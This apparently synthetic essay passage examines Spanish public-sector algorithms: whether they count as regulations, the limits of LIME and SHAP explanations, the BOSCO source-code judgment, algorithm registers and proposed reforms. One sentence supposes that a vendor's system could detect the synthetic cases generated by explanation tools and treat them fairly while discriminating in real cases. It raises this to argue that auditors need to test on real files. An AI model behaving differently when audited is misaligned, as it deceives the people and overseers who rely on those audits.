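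Cerrillo is more cautious and warns that judges and appeal bodies will need enough knowledge to assess what algorithms produce. The two views are compatible, since a judge may have the power to order an expert report but be unable to assess its quality. The lottery is an easy case because everyone agrees what a fair draw looks like. With a fraud model, two experts might measure bias differently and reach opposite conclusions, and the judge would have to decide which measure matters in law.

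In 2025 Huergo knew of no judgment that had annulled a decision because an authority neglected safeguards such as an impact assessment, though he expected that to change. He worries that officials will avoid useful systems if courts can annul their decisions over a missing document. That could happen, but as long as courts don't annul decisions on this ground, authorities have more reason to treat the safeguards as a formality.

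### Are algorithms regulations?

People could challenge the program itself if the law treated it as a regulation, a general rule that the government issues under a statute. Andrés Boix Palop argued for this in 2020. As Cerrillo Martínez summarises the argument, an algorithm functions as a regulation, so authorities should adopt it by the same procedure and publish it as they publish legal rules, and courts should review it in the same way. When a Spanish court annuls a regulation, it does so for everyone, so the authority could no longer apply the program to anybody. But the annulment would not normally reopen decisions that had already become final, such as fines that drivers had paid without appealing.

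Huergo replied in the same year that "algorithms are algorithms and regulations are regulations". He argued that some algorithms only assist officials, while others supplement legal rules or make decisions more objective. His later chapter suggests another reason for the distinction. A pension calculation is lawful if it follows pension law, whatever tool produced it, so the program has no legal force of its own.

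In the same chapter, in Gardini and colleagues, Huergo is closer to Boix than the slogan suggests. He writes that if an authority automates a decision that the law leaves to its discretion, the choice passes from the official to whoever writes the program. He compares this to inserting a new legal rule between the statute and the decision, and concludes that the authority needs a rule that permits the automation. The two jurists therefore disagree mainly about programs that apply fixed rules.

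Cerrillo replies that there is probably no single answer, because algorithms differ in their design, their purpose and how much they add to existing law. This is sensible, but somebody still has to judge how much a given program adds, which is harder than it looks. In the program for boiler grants, someone chose to treat the land register as conclusive proof of ownership, and Rosa lost her grant as a result. That rule wasn't in the law and nobody consulted the public about it, although the program seems only to apply the law's conditions.

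Boix's safeguards make most sense for choices like that one. Applying them to every line of code would be impractical, since an authority that retrains a model each month can't hold a public consultation each time. A regulation could instead fix the system's purpose, the data it may use and the maximum error rates for any group. The body named under article 41.2 could then update the program within those limits, and a court could annul any unlawful limits.

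## Explaining decisions and opening the code (2025 and 2026)

People can challenge a program or its decisions only if they can find out how the program works. Cerrillo returned to this problem in a 2025 working paper with Clara Velasco Rico, who teaches administrative law at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and is vice-president of the Catalan commission that protects access to public information.

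Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica*, distinguish transparency from explainability, which people often treat as the same thing. Transparency is the availability of information on a system's parts, data, purposes and operation. It serves those who check the system, mainly regulators, auditors and experts. Explainability is the capacity to give an affected person understandable reasons for a particular decision, so that she can decide whether to contest it.

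A government can explain a decision without opening the code, and vice versa. If it published the whole program that refused Marta her housing benefit, she still wouldn't know that the program had used her old salary. A letter with that explanation would be enough for her, but an auditor couldn't learn anything from it about other people's cases. Youssef needs both, because he couldn't discover the uneven inspections from an explanation of his own score.

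### Why a statement of reasons is not enough

Spanish law requires a statement of reasons for many administrative acts, but a brief account of the facts and legal grounds is enough. Cerrillo Martínez argues in the manual that explaining an automated decision goes further and is harder. The authority should say why the program reached its result, for example by indicating which data the program used.

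Rosa's boiler grant shows the difference between a statement of reasons and an explanation. A statement of reasons might be that the rules require her to own the home and she does not. This looks complete but doesn't help her find the mistake. An explanation would add that the program looked up the owner's name in the land register and found her late husband's.

There is more reason to disclose how a program reached a decision than how an official did, even if the law has only ever required officials to justify their conclusions, not to describe how they reached them. Rosa could telephone an official and ask, but she can't question a program that only compares records. The program also repeats the same hidden step for every widow who applies.

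The extra duty adds little work for a rule-based program, because the program can record each check as it makes it. The duty is harder to meet with machine learning. An authority can choose a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, or use a separate tool to explain a complex model's results. Cerrillo and Velasco concentrate on two such tools, LIME and SHAP.

### How LIME and SHAP work

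In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a tool that explains one result at a time without needing access to the code. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and records how the result changes. It then fits a simple linear model to these results. The simple model is accurate only for cases like the original, but it indicates which inputs had the most influence in those cases.

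LIME's explanation depends on how much it alters the copies. Marta's register entry shows an income of €19,000, and the limit is €12,000. If LIME varies her income by up to €2,000, the program refuses every copy, so income seems to have no effect. With changes of up to €10,000, some copies fall below the limit and income seems decisive.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. The members are the inputs, and the earnings are the change in the score. SHAP measures how much the score changes when each input is added to those already included, and averages this over every order in which the inputs could be added.

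Suppose a program scores how likely an applicant is to be eligible for a benefit. With no data about her, the score is 0.40, the average for all applicants. It is 0.70 with her income alone, 0.50 with her household size alone, and 0.90 with both.

| Order | Income adds | Household size adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Household size first | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.15 |

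Income therefore contributes 0.35 and household size 0.15, which add up to the rise of 0.50. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice the software uses shortcuts or a sample of them.

### Does SHAP keep explanations unbiased?

Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico write that SHAP's mathematical properties, among which they name symmetry, additivity and consistency, ensure that an explanation is neither biased nor arbitrary. Symmetry means that two inputs that always add the same amount to the score receive the same share. Additivity means that the shares sum to the whole change in the score. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds more, its share can't fall.

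These properties govern how SHAP divides a score, but they don't ensure that the score is right. If the applicant's household has shrunk since the last census and her score should be 0.60, SHAP will still divide the rise to 0.90 into 0.35 and 0.15. It would also divide the score of a model that penalised foreign applicants. The result might usefully reveal the penalty, but explaining a discriminatory decision accurately doesn't make it lawful.

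The properties don't rule out arbitrary choices either. The starting score of 0.40 came from comparing the applicant with all applicants. Suppose the programmer instead compares her with successful applicants, whose average score is 0.80. Her score might then be 0.75 with income alone, 0.95 with household size alone, and still 0.90 with both. Household size again contributes 0.15, but income now contributes −0.05. Both explanations satisfy all three properties, yet income is the main reason for her high score in the first and slightly lowers her score in the second.

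Related inputs cause a further problem. Income and rent usually rise together, and to measure how much income adds to a score, the software has to assume something about the rent. If it uses a random applicant's rent, it may score a person who earns €9,000 a year and pays €2,000 a month in rent. If it uses a rent typical of similar people, it can give rent part of the credit even when the model ignores rent, because rent is correlated with income.

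Cerrillo and Velasco acknowledge some of these limits. Drawing on Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, they warn that LIME and SHAP give approximations, not full legal justifications, and that the results can be unstable when data are closely related. They add that anyone using such an explanation as evidence or as formal reasons should bear this in mind. The warning is sound but hard to reconcile with their claim about bias.

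An authority should be especially careful with explanations from the company that sold it the system. A program could in principle detect the artificial cases that explanation tools generate and produce fair results for them, while discriminating in real cases. An auditor would therefore need to test the system on real files as well.

### The BOSCO case

Many public decisions need neither tool, because the law states the rules and the program only applies them. Spain's best-known dispute over an algorithm concerned such a program. The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) decided it in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the source of the details below.

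The *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. According to the judgment, it is 35%, or 50% for the severely vulnerable. Most households qualify through low income, but some groups, including large families, qualify whatever they earn. In November 2017 the government introduced BOSCO, a program that checks who is entitled. A household applies to its electricity company, which enters the details into BOSCO. The program reports whether the applicant meets the requirements, and the company must follow the result. BOSCO gives no reasons for a rejection, and applicants have no separate way to obtain them.

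Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions, reported that BOSCO was denying widows the discount and requiring consent from large families when the rules did not. On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document showing how the program worked. The ministry did not reply in time, which legally counts as a refusal.

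Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance. On 18 February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. The ministry then supplied a description of what the program did and test cases showing how it should respond to different types of applicant.

Civio sued for the code and lost twice. On 30 December 2021 a central administrative court ruled that the two documents were enough to show that the program worked correctly. This reasoning was weak because a description shows what a program is supposed to do, and the question was whether the code did it. The court also said that when BOSCO lacked the data to decide, the applicant could supply documents and would not be refused for that reason. Yet the ministerial order that the Supreme Court quotes requires the company to reject such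 an application. On 30 April 2024 the National High Court dismissed Civio's appeal, citing intellectual property and security.

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned both rulings and ordered the state to give Civio the code. It held that people have a constitutional right of access to public information, although this is not one of the "fundamental" rights that the constitution protects most strongly. It also held that when authorities automate decisions, especially about social rights, they must let people understand how the program works. This may "sometimes" require access to the source code, so that people can check whether the program follows the law.

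The Tribunal Supremo gave several reasons why a description was not enough. BOSCO decides who gets the discount without explaining its refusals, and an error in it affects many people. The duty to state reasons also applies to automated acts, and the reasons for BOSCO's decisions are in the parameters programmers wrote into its code. The court added that no independent authority ensured that such programs worked correctly. Spain already had its AI supervision agency by then, but a program that only applies fixed rules may well fall outside the agency's remit.

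The judgment has limits. The word "sometimes" means that each request still depends on weighing the competing interests, and the court did not decide whether BOSCO had made the mistakes that Civio reported. It also agreed with the state that BOSCO is neither an administrative act nor a regulation. That contradicts Boix's view that algorithms are regulations, although Civio did obtain one thing he wanted, the ability to read the program.

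The Council had already changed its mind. In a 2021 case about pension-calculation software, it decided that an algorithm is public information, and that people need access to it until independent audits or supervisors protect them equally well. It withdrew from the BOSCO case before the Supreme Court ruled. Ayuntamiento de Madrid (2025) has since discussed the judgment as especially relevant to requests for source code, and Cerrillo cites it in his manual as authority for a principle of "algorithmic transparency".

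### Property, security and evasion

The state argued that publishing BOSCO's code would harm its intellectual property. The Supreme Court accepted that the state held the copyright, but reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose matters little when a public body writes a program because the law requires one. The court also suggested ways to reduce the risk, such as a ban on sharing the code or a signed promise to use it only for the stated purpose. But if Civio couldn't show the code to anyone else, other programmers couldn't check its findings.

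A private supplier would have a stronger case for keeping its code secret, because it earns its income from the software, but European law limits how far trade secrets can justify withholding information. CCOO, a Spanish trade union confederation, argues that the BOSCO judgment and a February 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice set a common standard on explaining algorithms and on the limits of trade secrecy. An authority can also avoid much of the problem by making access to the code a condition of the purchase contract.

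The security objection was more serious. A ministry official had testified that attackers could study the code to find unknown weaknesses and reach connected databases with information on people's taxes, disabilities or status as victims of gender violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre advised that disclosing any program's code makes its weaknesses more severe.

The Tribunal Supremo did not deny the risk, but replied that a danger common to all source code can't by itself justify a refusal, because then nobody would ever get access to source code. The code contained no personal data, and the state had not shown the particular danger clearly enough. Openness can also improve security, because outsiders find weaknesses and programmers take more care when they expect others to read their work. The government had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. These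 arguments are convincing for BOSCO, but an authority that can point to a specific weakness would have good reason to repair it before releasing the code.

Cerrillo lists the risk of evasion among the reasons for secrecy. That risk hardly matters for BOSCO, because anyone who meets the legal conditions, even deliberately, is entitled to the discount. It matters much more for inspections, where a cheat who knew that a model never flagged claims under €500 could avoid inspection by claiming €499.

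The BOSCO judgment does not settle how much an authority must reveal about such a model. The lower courts mentioned the protection of inspection work but gave no reasons for it, so the Supreme Court dismissed the point. A sensible compromise would be to publish the model's purpose, the types of data it uses and its error rates for different groups, and show the exact thresholds only to an independent auditor. Spanish transparency law already provides for partial access when a limit on disclosure covers only some of the information.

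A strong need for secrecy can also be a warning about the model, because a tool that stops working when people learn its criteria is probably relying on signs that have little to do with the offence. A liar who knew how Veripol worked could have avoided the word "lawyer", while an honest victim who mentioned a lawyer would have looked more suspicious without knowing why.

### What registers and published data add

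Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico consider access to the code necessary but not sufficient, because few people can understand it. They recommend that authorities also describe the design in plain language.

A programmer can compare BOSCO's code with the decree line by line. But the fault in the program that suspended Youssef's payments was in the data, and the code would have been identical if inspectors had checked both districts equally. Cerrillo and Velasco want authorities to open the data used to train and test algorithms, but report that open-data portals seldom include it. Authorities could not simply publish people's fraud files, which contain personal information, but a table of how many people inspectors had checked in each district would have been enough to reveal the fault in Youssef's case.

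People also need to know that a system exists before they can ask about it. *Cap a la transparència algorítmica* (Cerrillo Martínez, Baim, Laukyte and colleagues, 2024), a report for Catalonia's school of public administration, lists what else they should know, including who decided to adopt the system and why, how it works, who designed it, who supervises it and what part humans play in its decisions.

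A public register can hold this information. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to create one, and the city network Eurocities has developed a common format with up to 49 fields. The United Kingdom has required all central government departments to use its standard since 2024. Spain was further behind when Cerrillo and Velasco did their survey in spring 2025. Barcelona had promised a register in 2021 but had not opened it. A Catalan register of AI in health care covered 170 tools, but the public could see only aggregate information.

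Spain's 2021 royal decree on electronic administration requires authorities to list their automated actions online and describe the design, the data and the means of holding someone to account. But the list covers only automated actions, so an authority can leave out a tool that only advises officials.

### The 2025 proposal

Cerrillo and Velasco end their working paper with draft amendments to Spain's two main administrative laws, and in the same year they published a book of proposals, *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en España*. Part of what they want was already in a 1992 law, which required authorities to publicise the characteristics of the programs they used. Current legislation has no equally clear rule.

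Their amendments to Law 39/2015, on administrative procedure, would give people involved in a procedure the right to plain-language information about any AI system used in automated action. Authorities would have to state in each automated decision that a machine made it and refer the person to a web page about the system. French law already requires authorities to tell people when an algorithm made a decision and to let them know they can ask for the algorithm's rules.

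The amendments to Law 40/2015 are aimed more at people who check systems. Before automating an act, authorities would have to follow a set procedure to set the technical specifications, the training data and the arrangements for supervision and audit. They would also have to publish impact assessments and enter every AI system in a public register. An authority could use another's register by agreement, which would help small municipalities such as Rois.

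The register would be the biggest improvement, because it would include AI systems that only advise officials. BOSCO might not count as AI, but it would still appear in the separate list of automated actions. A simple scoring tool that uses no AI and only advises officials could be missing from both. The draft also has no specific provision on source code, so people who wanted it would still have to request it and hope that the balance of interests favoured them, as Civio did for seven years.

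The more surprising gap is that the draft never expressly obliges an authority to explain its decision to Marta or Rosa. It only requires authorities to design AI systems so that their decisions can be explained. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico carefully distinguish information about a system from reasons for a decision, yet the new individual right covers only the system's scope and operation. One more sentence would fix this, requiring authorities to state in each automated refusal which condition the person failed to meet, what information the program used to decide that, and where that information came from.
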